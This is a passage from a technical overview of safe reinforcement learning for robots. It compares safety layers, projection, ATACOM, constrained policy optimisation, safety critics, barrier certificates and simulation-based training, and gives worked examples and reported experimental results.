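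The layer can also reject actions that meet its own safety standard, because designers rarely know the exact bounds and so round up. If the sensor in fact never errs by more than 0.02 m, the true total is 0.09 m and the robot could use the corridor without ever touching a wall. The layer still rejects the corridor because it allows only actions it can prove safe using the rounded-up bounds, which are only some of the safe actions.

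The usual reply is to make the safety layer less conservative, with a better sensor or a margin that depends on speed. If the robot drives at a quarter of its speed, the drift shrinks from 0.04 m to 0.01 m and the total margin falls to 0.09 m, so the robot can fit through the corridor and reach its goal. However, driving through the corridor then takes four times as long.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, saw a similar effect with an older method, SafeLayer. In their simulation, a wheeled robot had to cross a room while a second robot drove around without responding to it. SafeLayer performed much worse here than in tasks with a stationary table or shelf. According to Liu and colleagues, SafeLayer corrects an action only once the robot violates a constraint, so it needs a larger safety margin when obstacles move,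 and that margin limits how well the robot performs its task.

### Less room to explore

A safety layer can also slow learning when it leaves the robot enough room to pass through the corridor. With a margin of 0.08 m, the robot's centre may move only 0.02 m to either side of the middle, although the walls would allow 0.10 m. A robot that drives 5 degrees off course from the middle reaches that limit after 0.23 m. An untrained policy strays much further off course, so the layer intervenes almost constantly and the robot mostly experiences corrected actions.

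Some layers shorten the robot's movements, and this can be surprisingly expensive. A robot that makes $n$ independent random moves of length $\ell$ typically ends up about $\ell\sqrt{n}$ from where it started. To come across a reward at distance $D$, it needs roughly

$$n\approx\left(\frac{D}{\ell}\right)^2$$

moves. A layer that halves every move therefore quadruples the time until an untrained robot first finds the reward. By preventing collisions that would end episodes early, the layer can win back some of this time.

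### Standing still

A robot whose fallback controller is a full stop can get stuck. Suppose the policy always proposes the same action in the same state. When the safety layer rejects that action, the robot stops. If nothing else in the room moves, the state stays the same, so the policy proposes the same action and the layer rejects it again. The robot stays there until the time limit, even if a slight turn would free it. In a milder version of the problem, the robot repeatedly drives up to the safety limit and brakes.

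Exploration randomly varies the robot's proposed actions, so a stopped robot usually moves again sooner or later. If one proposal in 20 passes the check, the robot moves about 15 times in a 300-step episode. But designers often switch the randomness off after training, and the robot may then stop permanently. Training doesn't reliably prevent this, because every rejected proposal leads to the same stop and the same reward. The agent can learn that standing still is bad without learning which proposal would be better.

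Groups of robots make the problem worse, since one robot's emergency stop can put another in danger. Zhang and colleagues trained three or four simulated robots to drive to separate goals among three or four obstacles. They penalised collisions during training, but added a safety layer, with hard braking as the fallback, only after training.

The simplest layer treats the group as a single robot. If any member's next action could leave it unable to stop in time, every robot brakes. MAMPS, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, first brakes only the robots in danger. It then simulates the result, brakes any others that the first stop has endangered, and repeats this until the simulation shows no robot in danger. For example, one robot brakes for an obstacle and a second brakes to avoid hitting the first, while a third drives on. If the procedure gets stuck, MAMPS brakes them all, which is safe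 by the same induction as for a single robot.

Zhang and colleagues ran 500 episodes for each combination. With four robots, four obstacles and no layer, individual robots avoided collisions in less than half of the episodes. With either layer, every robot was safe in every episode. Under MAMPS the robots reached their goals less often than without a layer. The difference was small with three robots and large with four, probably because robots that meet more often have to brake more often. The simple layer did far worse than MAMPS at reaching goals, often by a factor of ten.

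The drop in goals reached overstates how much success robots must give up to be safe, for two reasons. First, a robot in this experiment could collide on the way and still count as having reached its goal. In the most crowded setting, fewer than half of the unprotected robots can have arrived without a collision, however many reached their goals. Second, the policies were trained without the layer, so the robots couldn't learn to keep enough distance to avoid triggering its braking. Zhang and colleagues expected that others could narrow the gap. Since then, some researchers have trained robots with the layer active and a penalty for triggering it. Markgraf and colleagues cite 2025 work by Dawood and colleagues that does this for several robots navigating together.

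### When the nearest safe action is the wrong one

Projection avoids bringing the robot to a full stop by choosing the safe action nearest to the one proposed. But the nearest safe action isn't always the best one, and the correction can mislead the learning algorithm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) analyses both problems.

Suppose that a robot has to follow a bend with a radius of 1 m, and that each action consists of a speed $v$ in metres per second and a turning rate $\omega$ in radians per second. To stay on the bend, the robot needs a turning rate equal to its speed. Let the agent's estimate of the return be

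$$Q(v,\omega)=-(v-1)^2-4(\omega-v)^2 ,$$

which is highest at $v=\omega=1$. Now the layer limits the speed to 0.5 m/s. Projection reduces the speed and leaves the turning rate at 1, so the robot drives in a circle of radius 0.5 m and cuts the bend. The value of this action is −1.25. The best safe action halves both numbers, and its value is −0.25.

For Q-learning, where the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, Gros and colleagues recommend dropping the projection. Instead, they have the agent search for the highest value among only the safe actions, both when it acts and when it updates its estimates.

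Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, by calculating how a small change in its parameters would change the return. If this calculation ignores the safety layer's projection, it can push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose that the policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and proposes $v=\omega=\theta$. At $\theta=1$ the layer reduces the speed to 0.5 and leaves the turning rate at 1. For these executed values, $Q$ rises by 5 per unit of extra speed and falls by 4 per unit of extra turning rate. An update that ignores the layer adds the two effects, gets $5-4=+1$ and increases $\theta$. But the layer blocks the extra speed, so only the turning rate goes up and the robot cuts the bend more sharply. In this example the sum is +1 for every $\theta$ above 0.5, so later updates repeat the error.

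Gros and colleagues derived the missing correction. If $\pi_\theta$ is the policy's proposal and $a$ the executed action, the update should follow

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; M(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\bigr],$$

where the matrix $M$ removes the directions that the layer blocks. On the bend, $M$ removes the effect of speed and keeps the effect of turning rate. The slope is then −4, and the update lowers $\theta$ until the robot drives at the best safe action. For policies that draw their actions at random, the algorithm can do without the matrix if it combines the probability of the proposed action with the value of the executed one. Gros and colleagues did not investigate how much performance a robot loses without these corrections, and they expect the answer to depend on the problem.

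### Telling the policy that it was overruled

The correction makes the layer part of the policy, so the algorithm accounts for what the layer does to each proposal. Treating the layer as part of the environment instead avoids the wrong slope but leads to the flat estimates described earlier.

The flat region remains when the layer is part of the policy. For a robot driving straight at a wall, the only direction is the blocked one, so $M$ is zero and the update is zero too. Markgraf and colleagues point out that errors in the agent's estimates can help when the layer is part of the environment, but not when it is part of the policy. They compared the two arrangements on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy gives one fixed action per state, putting the layer inside the policy gave clearly worse results in every task except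 the pendulum, and several training runs failed to converge. With A2C, whose policy draws actions at random, both arrangements lead to the same updates.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. When the layer is part of the environment, the penalty lowers the reward, so the agent also learns which actions will cause corrections later. When the layer is part of the policy, designers usually add the penalty only to the current update, which pulls an unsafe proposal to the edge of the set of safe actions but no farther in. Markgraf and colleagues therefore trained a second estimator to predict the sum of future penalties, which can move the policy farther inside the safe set.

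With one of these two additions, the layer inside the policy matched or beat the penalised alternative in each task with TD3, but its training took 3 to 12 times as much computation time. With A2C, penalties slightly lowered the return in the navigation task, where the best path runs close to the obstacles.

### ATACOM: shrinking the actions near a limit

ATACOM, short for Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold, converts every action the policy proposes, not only the unsafe ones, into one that keeps the constraints satisfied. Puze Liu and colleagues introduced the method in 2021, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) presents its theory and applies it to a physical robot that plays air hockey.

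The designer writes each safety condition as $k(s)\le 0$ and adds a slack variable $\mu\ge 0$, which measures the room that is left:

$$k(s)+\mu=0 .$$

All pairs of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. A robot that moves only along this surface, in its tangent directions, never violates the condition.

Take a robot at distance $d$ from a wall, and suppose that the policy sets its speed directly. The condition is $-d\le 0$, so the slack is simply $\mu=d$. ATACOM adds an artificial input $w$ and lets the slack change at the rate $\alpha(\mu)\,w$, where

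$$\alpha(\mu)=e^{\beta\mu}-1 .$$

This factor is zero when no room is left. If $u$ is the robot's executed speed towards the wall, staying on the surface requires $u+\alpha(\mu)\,w=0$. The policy proposes a speed $u_{\text{prop}}$, and projecting the pair $(u_{\text{prop}},0)$ onto the solutions of this equation gives

$$u=\frac{\alpha(\mu)^2}{1+\alpha(\mu)^2}\;u_{\text{prop}} .$$

The fraction is almost 1 far from the wall and 0 at the wall. The parameter $\beta$ determines where the slowdown begins, and lower values give a wider margin. The table shows what happens to a proposed speed of 1 m/s when $\beta=5$. Its last column is for the extension discussed below.

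| Distance to the wall | Towards the wall | Away from it, original ATACOM | Away from it, directional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m | 0.98 m/s | 0.98 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.75 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.30 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0.07 m/s | 0.07 m/s | 1.00 m/s |

This addresses several of the problems above. The robot needs no emergency stop, and movement parallel to the wall stays at full speed. Different proposed actions lead to different executed speeds, so the estimates don't become completely flat, although the differences are tiny close to the wall. The calculation takes a few matrix operations rather than a search for the nearest safe action.

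Its guarantee depends on the same kind of knowledge as other verified layers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a presentation of the method, lists two limitations: the designer must fix and verify the constraints for each task, and must fully know the robot's dynamics. When Liu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to deliver a cup of water next to a moving person, it still collided about 9 times on average in 2 million training steps.

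The third column of the table shows where ATACOM wastes time. The formula slows the robot as much when it retreats from the wall as when it approaches, so a robot 5 cm from the wall that tries to back away at 1 m/s at first moves at only 7 cm/s. It needs about 0.75 s to get 0.40 m from the wall, compared with 0.35 s at full speed. An untrained policy that changes direction at random stays near the wall even longer.

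### What the directional version recovers

In July 2026, Magliano and colleagues published an extension of ATACOM called ATACOM-DC, for directional constraints. At each step, it calculates whether the proposed action would bring the robot closer to each limit. It scales down only motion toward a limit and ignores limits the robot is moving away from. Since the change affects only actions that are already safe, the original guarantee still holds if the model is perfect.

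Magliano and colleagues tested the extension in simulation on a seven-jointed arm that plays air hockey, a three-jointed arm that plays a simpler version of the game, and a drone that follows a moving target around a pillar. Each experiment used soft actor-critic as the learning algorithm and ran with 15 random seeds. In every task the robots learned faster than with the original ATACOM and generally performed better at the end. The gain mattered most for the seven-jointed arm, which hit the puck faster and scored more often. The paper shows these results as learning curves and doesn't give the gain as a percentage.

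During the first rounds of training, the looser layer let the robots move more, and they violated the constraints more often than with the original. Later, the looser layer usually led to fewer violations or about as many, because the robots could move away from the limits quickly. Violations stayed close to zero throughout with both versions. The seven-jointed arm also had small violations when it moved fast, because the layer's model leaves out the motor torques and the low-level controller.

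Whether the unprotected agent performed better depended on the task. Unprotected soft actor-critic did better with the drone, and with the three-jointed arm when the policy controlled acceleration, but it was still violating the constraints at the end of training. Part of its lead came from behaviour that no safety method should allow. With the seven-jointed arm, the unprotected agent failed to learn the task at all. In that case the layer's information about the constraints helped the agent learn, which is hard to reconcile with the view that safety always reduces success.

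*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes D-ATACOM, a version of ATACOM for designers who cannot write the constraints down. It learns from experience how much constraint violation to expect from each state. In air hockey it was safer than the competing methods but learned more slowly. Magliano and colleagues found that directional constraints speed up its learning when the policy controls the arm's velocity, but found no clear effect when the policy controls acceleration. They also tried learning the constraint itself, without predicting later violations. This version learned fastest and had the fewest violations once they fixed the safety threshold and removed the warm-up, an initial phase in which the robot moves without constraints to collect data.

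## The case for learning what is dangerous and accepting a few accidents

The safety layers described so far require someone to describe the danger before training starts. That is hard when a robot arm has to push a tall block across a table without toppling it. Whether the block falls depends on its weight, the friction underneath it and the height at which the arm touches it, and the designer may not know any of these. The robot can only observe a fall after it has happened.

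Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used this task in their experiments in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. They assume that the robot's only information about danger is a signal it receives when an accident happens. They think learning complex skills without any failures is probably impossible. They point out that people and animals also fail regularly but quickly learn to be careful. The researchers want a robot to do the same and have few accidents.

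### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose that a robot comes to a fork in a corridor and has to turn left or right. In one world, the left branch ends in an open stairwell and the right branch leads to the goal. In another world, the branches are the other way round. The robot's sensors show the same picture at the fork in both worlds, and nothing in its earlier experience distinguishes them. Whatever learning method it uses, it therefore turns left with the same probability $p$ in both. It falls with probability $p$ in one world and $1-p$ in the other, and

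$$\max(p,\,1-p)\ \ge\ \tfrac12 .$$

So every method has at least an even chance of an accident in one of the two worlds. If there were ten branches and only one was fatal, the best method would have a one in ten chance of an accident in the worst case.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues go further and write that zero failures is impossible for a robot that learns only from accident signals. Their argument shows only that zero failures can't be guaranteed, since a robot could take the safe branch every time by luck. But a robot that turned right and survived still hasn't learned that the left branch is fatal, so it may turn left and fall on a later trip.

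One fall is enough to identify which world the robot is in. If stairwells look alike, a neural network trained on a few falls may also recognise the next stairwell before the robot reaches it. The robot then has few accidents, even in a large building. It may have to discover each danger by having an accident if every danger looks different.

### Knowledge that removes the dilemma

The argument applies only if the robot has to turn and cannot tell the two worlds apart. Four kinds of prior knowledge can change this, though some help only in combination.

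With a safe starting policy, the robot can drive up and down the corridor indefinitely instead of turning into a branch. That alone won't get it to the goal, because driving in the corridor doesn't reveal which branch has the stairwell.

Smooth dynamics let the robot go a little farther. Suppose the floor of the fatal branch tilts gradually towards the drop. The designer knows the tilt increases by at most 2 degrees every 10 cm and the robot tips over at 20 degrees. If the robot measures a tilt of 4 degrees, it can safely advance up to 80 cm, measure again and turn back if necessary. A level floor with a sharp edge would violate the assumption, and the robot would drive over the edge.

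Recorded data can distinguish the worlds before training starts, but often only because another robot has already had the accident. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) compared their method with two others that need such data. They gave each of these other methods 40,000 steps recorded from a mixture of safe and unsafe attempts, and did not count the accidents in those recordings.

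Warning signals before harm also help. In one task used by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, a simulated robot has to cross a maze with traps. It can spend 24 steps inside traps without lasting harm, and the 25th ends the episode. A robot that could read a count of these steps would have plenty of warning, but in their experiments the robot received a signal only at the 25th step.

### Putting a price on accidents

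Many researchers who accept some accidents use an expected-cost constraint with a limit $d$. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected cost. The Lagrangian method converts the limit into a price:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the fine in OpenAI's example of the self-driving car. The algorithm improves the policy at the current fine, then adjusts the fine according to the average cost $\hat J_c$ of recent episodes, and repeats both steps:

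$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\bigr).$$

Suppose the limit is 0.1 falls per episode, the step size $\eta$ is 0.5 and the fine starts at zero. If the robot falls in 60 percent of its early episodes, each update raises the fine by 0.25. If the robot starts to avoid falls only when the fine reaches 5, that takes 20 updates. With 50 episodes per update, it will have fallen about 600 times by then. Even if it then stops falling altogether, each update lowers the fine by only 0.05, so the robot may remain too cautious for a long time.

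The robot can also have accidents even when the method works perfectly. Suppose a delivery robot has a slow route that is always safe and earns a reward of 10, and a shortcut that earns 12 but causes an accident half the time. If the limit is an average of 0.1 accidents per trip, the best permitted policy takes the shortcut on one trip in five. It earns 10.4 on average and has an accident on one trip in ten. Because the limit applies to the average, the optimal policy has as many accidents as the limit allows whenever having more of them would increase the reward.

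Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, tries to keep each new policy within the limit instead of waiting for a fine to take effect. Joshua Achiam and colleagues proposed it in 2017, and Oh and colleagues later used it as a rival to their safety layer. Starting from the current policy $\pi_k$, the algorithm looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\Vert\,\pi)\le\delta .$$

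The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the action probabilities of the two policies differ. The algorithm keeps this difference small because data from the current policy are unreliable for predicting the results of very different behaviour. If no nearby policy meets the cost limit, the algorithm uses the next update only to reduce the cost as much as it can, without considering the reward.

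If these calculations were exact, a robot that started within the limit would stay within it throughout training. In practice, CPO estimates costs from a limited number of episodes and assumes that they change linearly around the current policy. In tests by Luo and Ma on four simple balancing tasks, CPO had many accidents even though it started from a safe policy. In some runs it eventually found a good policy and accidents became much rarer, but in others the accidents continued until training ended.

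### Setting the limit to zero

A designer who wants no accidents could set $d=0$. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero means accidents have probability zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue for this limit wherever a violation would be catastrophic. They also tried a limit of 15 with existing algorithms. On the easier tasks, the robots became much less safe and earned hardly any more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more but were again clearly less safe.

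A limit of zero causes problems for both methods described above. In the Lagrangian method, the fine can never fall, because the average cost is never below the limit. The result then depends heavily on the initial fine, so the designer faces the same difficulty as with a fixed penalty.

A robot trained with CPO can learn to avoid its task. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from a kitchen with a hot stove. It can have fewer accidents by learning not to touch the stove or not to enter the kitchen. If staying out reduces accidents faster, CPO trains the robot to stay out. Wagner and colleagues construct a small example with the same structure and show that no CPO update makes the robot more likely to enter than it was at the start, so it never learns the safe policy that would have earned the most reward.

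SB-TRPO, short for Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation, asks for less cost reduction at each update. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest expected cost of any policy close to $\pi_k$. The new policy has to satisfy

$$J_c(\pi)\ \le\ J_c(\pi_k)-\beta\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_k)-c_k^*\bigr),$$

and among the nearby policies that do, the algorithm chooses the one with the highest expected return. In the main experiments $\beta$ was 0.75. If the current cost is 8 and the best nearby policy would lower it to 4, CPO goes all the way to 4. SB-TRPO accepts any cost up to 5 and uses the remaining freedom to improve at the task. For the robot in the kitchen, this can mean learning to handle the stove.

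Wagner and colleagues proved that with exact updates and a finite number of states and actions, the cost converges to the lowest achievable value, which is zero if a perfectly safe policy exists. For $\beta$ below 1, the return also converges to the highest value possible at that cost. The practical algorithm only approximates these updates. It calculates one step that increases the reward and another that reduces the cost, then mixes them.

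SB-TRPO was compared with ten other algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each with a cost limit of zero and 20 million training steps. On the three easier tasks, 98 to 100 percent of SB-TRPO's episodes were free of violations. On the four harder ones, where wheeled robots push boxes or drive to goals among hazards, the share was between 66 and 79 percent. The table shows results for one of the harder tasks, in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals. An episode with any violation counts as zero reward.

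| Algorithm | Episodes without a violation | Average reward, unsafe episodes counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 |

CPO was the safest of these five methods, but its robot failed at the task. SB-TRPO aims for zero violations and combined safety and reward better than the others, but only 68 percent of its episodes were free of violations. It is not ready for a robot that works beside people, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the robot goes into use.

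They attribute part of the remaining gap to rare accident signals and noisy estimates. A batch of 20 episodes without an accident gives an estimated cost of zero, so the algorithm has nothing to correct, but the true accident rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. They do not aim to prevent accidents during training because they assume training takes place in a simulator or another controlled environment.

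### Safety critics

Lagrangian methods and CPO change the policy between batches of episodes, but within an episode the robot executes whatever action the policy selects. A safety critic adds a check on single actions. It is a second neural network that estimates the probability of a later accident if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The robot learns this estimate much as it learns action values, with accidents in place of rewards:

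$$Q_C(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ \mathbb E\bigl[\,c(s')+(1-c(s'))\,\gamma\,Q_C(s',a')\,\bigr],$$

where $c(s')$ is 1 if the next state is an accident and 0 otherwise. If a push leaves the block leaning, and a leaning block falls at the next step three times out of ten, the estimate for that push approaches 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.99, an accident that is certain to happen 50 steps later counts as only about 0.6.

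A safety critic is a safety layer that the robot learns from its own experience, so it offers little protection at the start of training. Later, it can still be wrong about actions the robot has not tried. If the arm has only pushed gently so far, the critic may extrapolate from those pushes and assign a low accident probability to a hard one.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues make the critic deliberately pessimistic about such actions. Their algorithm, Conservative Safety Critics, trains the network to minimise

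$$\alpha\,\Bigl(\mathbb E_{a\,\text{recorded}}\bigl[Q_C(s,a)\bigr]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[Q_C(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(Q_C(s,a)-\text{target}\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The squared term fits the estimates to the update rule above. The term weighted by $\alpha$ lowers the estimates for actions the robot has already taken and raises them for actions the policy now proposes. The two effects largely cancel for actions common in both groups. If the policy begins to favour hard pushes that are rare in the data, their estimated risk goes up.

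Before each step, the algorithm draws actions from the policy until one has an estimated risk below a threshold. In practice, it compares 100 draws and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none meets the threshold. The policy update also penalizes estimated risk with a Lagrangian term and limits how far the new policy may move from the old one.

Together, these measures give an upper bound on the accident probability of each new policy. With high probability,

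$$\Pr[\text{accident}]\ \le\ \chi+\zeta+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}-\Delta\right).$$

Here $\chi$ is the accident probability the designer permits, $\zeta$ the sampling error, $\Delta$ the critic's average overestimate and $\delta$ the limit on the policy change. The term $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in accident risk, in any state, caused by the new policy's choice of actions. A more pessimistic critic (larger $\Delta$) and smaller policy updates (smaller $\delta$) both help by lowering the bound.

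The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee for a particular robot. With the experimental settings $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the part that depends on $\epsilon_C$ is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$, so a change of one percentage point in a single state adds 14 to a bound on a probability. In the worst case, the overestimate would cancel this only if $\Delta$ exceeded 28, but the critic's estimates cannot exceed 1.

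Bharadhwaj and colleagues also proved that if the designer lowers the permitted probability of an accident in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ as training goes on, the total number of accidents grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. Training for four times as long then at most doubles the bound, so accidents become steadily rarer but need not stop.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks. A point-shaped robot and a car each had to avoid traps, a seven-jointed arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without letting it leave a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. With a permitted accident probability of 3 percent, the method reduced the failure rate by up to 50 percent compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and the robots earned about as much reward or more. The paper plots the accident rates for each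 task but does not state the numbers.

Even with the permitted probability of an accident set to zero, quite a few accidents occurred early in training, while the critic was still inaccurate. The average accident rate fell below the specified threshold after about 500 episodes. For the walking robot, all the algorithms also needed to start with a controller that could already keep it standing, a requirement that the general description of the method leaves out.

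Other methods with learned risk estimates involve the same compromise in setting the threshold for intervention. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), the robot switches between a policy that pursues goals and another that restores safety. On a cart-pole task, a high risk threshold let the robot reach more of its surroundings but made exploration catastrophically unsafe. A low threshold for switching to the safety policy and back gave the best safety. Using separate thresholds for the two switches was much less stable.

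### Zero violations from a safe start

Luo and Ma object that these methods cannot reach zero accidents during training because they learn what is unsafe by comparing safe attempts with unsafe ones. Even on a pendulum with only two state variables, the methods they tested needed at least 80 unsafe attempts. Their own algorithm, CRABS, starts with more information, because the designer specifies which states count as accidents and supplies a safe policy that earns almost no reward, such as one that only keeps a pole balanced. The designer does not supply a model of the robot's dynamics or any recorded data.

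CRABS uses the safe policy to collect data near the starting state and trains several neural networks to predict the next state. Their predictions usually agree where the robot has plenty of data and diverge elsewhere, so the spread serves as a measure of uncertainty. The algorithm then learns a barrier certificate, a function $h$ that is positive at the start and negative in every accident state. It also has to satisfy

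$$h(s)\ge 0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad h(s')\ge 0\ \text{ for every predicted next state } s'.$$

If the predictions cover what really happens, a robot that follows the certified policy cannot leave the region where $h\ge 0$. The proof uses the same induction as for a verified layer, except that the algorithm learns both the model and the safe set.

To train the certificate, the algorithm searches the region for states from which a prediction takes the robot outside, and changes $h$ to remove them. It then improves the policy without letting it leave the region. The robot explores by adding noise to this policy. If none of the noisy actions passes the check, it takes the certified action. New data make the predictions more accurate, so the region can grow and the robot can explore farther.

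Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart. In three of them, the best policies must come close to an accident. One task rewards the cart for moving farther from the centre, but counts an accident if the cart goes more than 0.9 units away or the pole tilts more than about 11 degrees. CRABS had no accidents in four runs on each task. The other methods often had hundreds, even though soft actor-critic and CPO also started from a safe policy. Soft actor-critic earned the most reward on the two cart tasks, so avoiding accidents came with some loss of performance on those tasks.

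The result is consistent with the argument from the two worlds. CRABS has a safe policy to fall back on, is given a definition of which states are accidents, and relies on its predictions being accurate slightly beyond the data. A pendulum moves smoothly, so what happens at 20 degrees is a good guide to what happens at 21. The same extrapolation would fail at the edge of an unmarked stairwell.

Luo and Ma don't claim a formal guarantee, because nobody can yet ensure that the networks' predictions always include the true next state. Their tasks had only two to four state variables. Luo and Ma found it harder to learn an accurate enough model with more variables, and left such tasks as an open problem. A version with a handwritten certificate instead of a learned one had many accidents and earned little reward, so the method's zero accidents didn't come from the safe starting policy alone.

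### Keeping every update within the limit

Robust safe gradient flow also starts from a safe policy but needs no model of the dynamics. It checks the learning updates for safety instead of the robot's actions. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues develop it for physical robots in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy network, and let $V(\theta)$ be the policy's accident probability minus the permitted probability. The policy meets the limit if $V(\theta)\le 0$. An ordinary algorithm would change the parameters in some direction $g$ that increases the reward. Robust safe gradient flow instead uses the direction $\xi$ closest to $g$ that satisfies

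$$\alpha\,V(\theta)+\nabla V(\theta)^{\top}\xi+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2\ \le\ 0,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that the designer chooses. The condition resembles that of a control barrier function. Far below the limit, the accident probability may rise, but the permitted rise shrinks as the policy approaches the limit.

Suppose a policy has one parameter, its accident probability is 1 percent and the limit is 5 percent, so $V=-0.04$. Increasing the parameter raises the accident probability with a slope of 0.1, and the update based on reward alone is $\xi=1$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the condition is $-0.04+0.1\,\xi+0.05\,\xi^2\le 0$, which allows $\xi$ up to about 0.34. The robot still improves at the task, but about a third as fast as it would without the check. If the accident probability were already 5 percent, the condition would allow no positive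 $\xi$.

The algorithm has to estimate $V$ and its slope from a finite number of episodes, so the limit holds only approximately. If $h_k$ is the step size of update $k$, the bound after $t$ updates is

$$V(\theta_t)\ \le\ \Pi_t\,V(\theta_0)+(1-\Pi_t)\,\bar c,\qquad \Pi_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}(1-\alpha h_k),$$

with high probability. The error term $\bar c$ depends on the bias of the estimates and on the number of episodes per update. If the first policy is safe, $V$ never exceeds $\bar c$ at any point in training. If it is unsafe, the excess shrinks towards that level. The bound limits the accident probability of each policy but does not set it to zero.

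A large network requires an enormous number of episodes. The policy that Mestres and colleagues trained to squat has 163,840 connections between its hidden layers. For each update, an error tolerance of 0.1 and 99 percent confidence would require about 590 million episodes, even if every component of the estimated slope stayed between −1 and 1. Mestres and colleagues used 4,096 simulated robots, each of which took 24 steps per update. They acknowledge that their experiments don't meet the episode requirement or some of the theory's other assumptions.

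The bound is also very weak for an unsafe first policy at the settings used for squatting. With $\alpha=0.00002$ and a step size of 0.5, the factor $\Pi_t$ is still about 0.94 after the full training run of roughly 6,000 updates, so the bound guarantees only about a 6 percent reduction in the initial excess. The robots became safe much faster in the experiments, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from the measurements.

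Mestres and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to walk, squat and crawl. While squatting, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 m above the ground, and while crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 0.2 m. Their method kept the robot within these limits far better than PPO, a standard algorithm without constraints. On squatting, it was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it earned more reward than CPO and about the same as PPO-Lagrangian. PPO with a fixed penalty for violations did about as well, but only when the penalty was right for the task.

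They also trained a small Crazyflie drone to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The method kept the share of episodes with a violation low throughout training and achieved a return comparable to PPO's, although PPO received penalties for coming too close to obstacles. All training was in simulation and took roughly 500 to 800 million steps per task. The finished policies then controlled the physical robots without further learning. The humanoid squatted and crawled within its height limits, which the PPO policies violated, and the drone avoided two obstacles that approached it.

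## The case for having the accidents in simulation

Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid and drone entirely in simulation. Many researchers do this because it is the simplest way to deal with accidents during training. A simulated humanoid that falls can be reset instantly, and nobody has to work out beforehand which actions are dangerous. The robot may still have to fall down a simulated stairwell before it learns to avoid stairwells, but the fall doesn't damage any hardware.

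### Thousands of robots at once

Simulation is also fast. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues simulated thousands of copies of the four-legged robot ANYmal at once on one graphics processor. They trained a walking policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for uneven ground in twenty, then transferred the policies to the real robot.

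Humanoids, which have more joints and fall more easily, took hours to train in simulation until recently. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) cut this to 15 minutes on a single graphics card for two models, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. In their hardest setting, the simulator shoved each robot every one to three seconds, and an episode ended as soon as any part except the feet touched the ground. To train a physical G1 this way, someone would have to repeatedly push it over, pick it up and repair it, for a policy that might turn out to be useless.

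### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator only approximates the robot and its surroundings, and researchers call the difference the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) traces it to many causes. Simulated joints are usually rigid, while real ones flex and have play in them. A real battery loses voltage under load, so the motors deliver less torque when the robot needs it most. Simulated people tend to follow fixed movement patterns, which matters for an arm that works beside a person.

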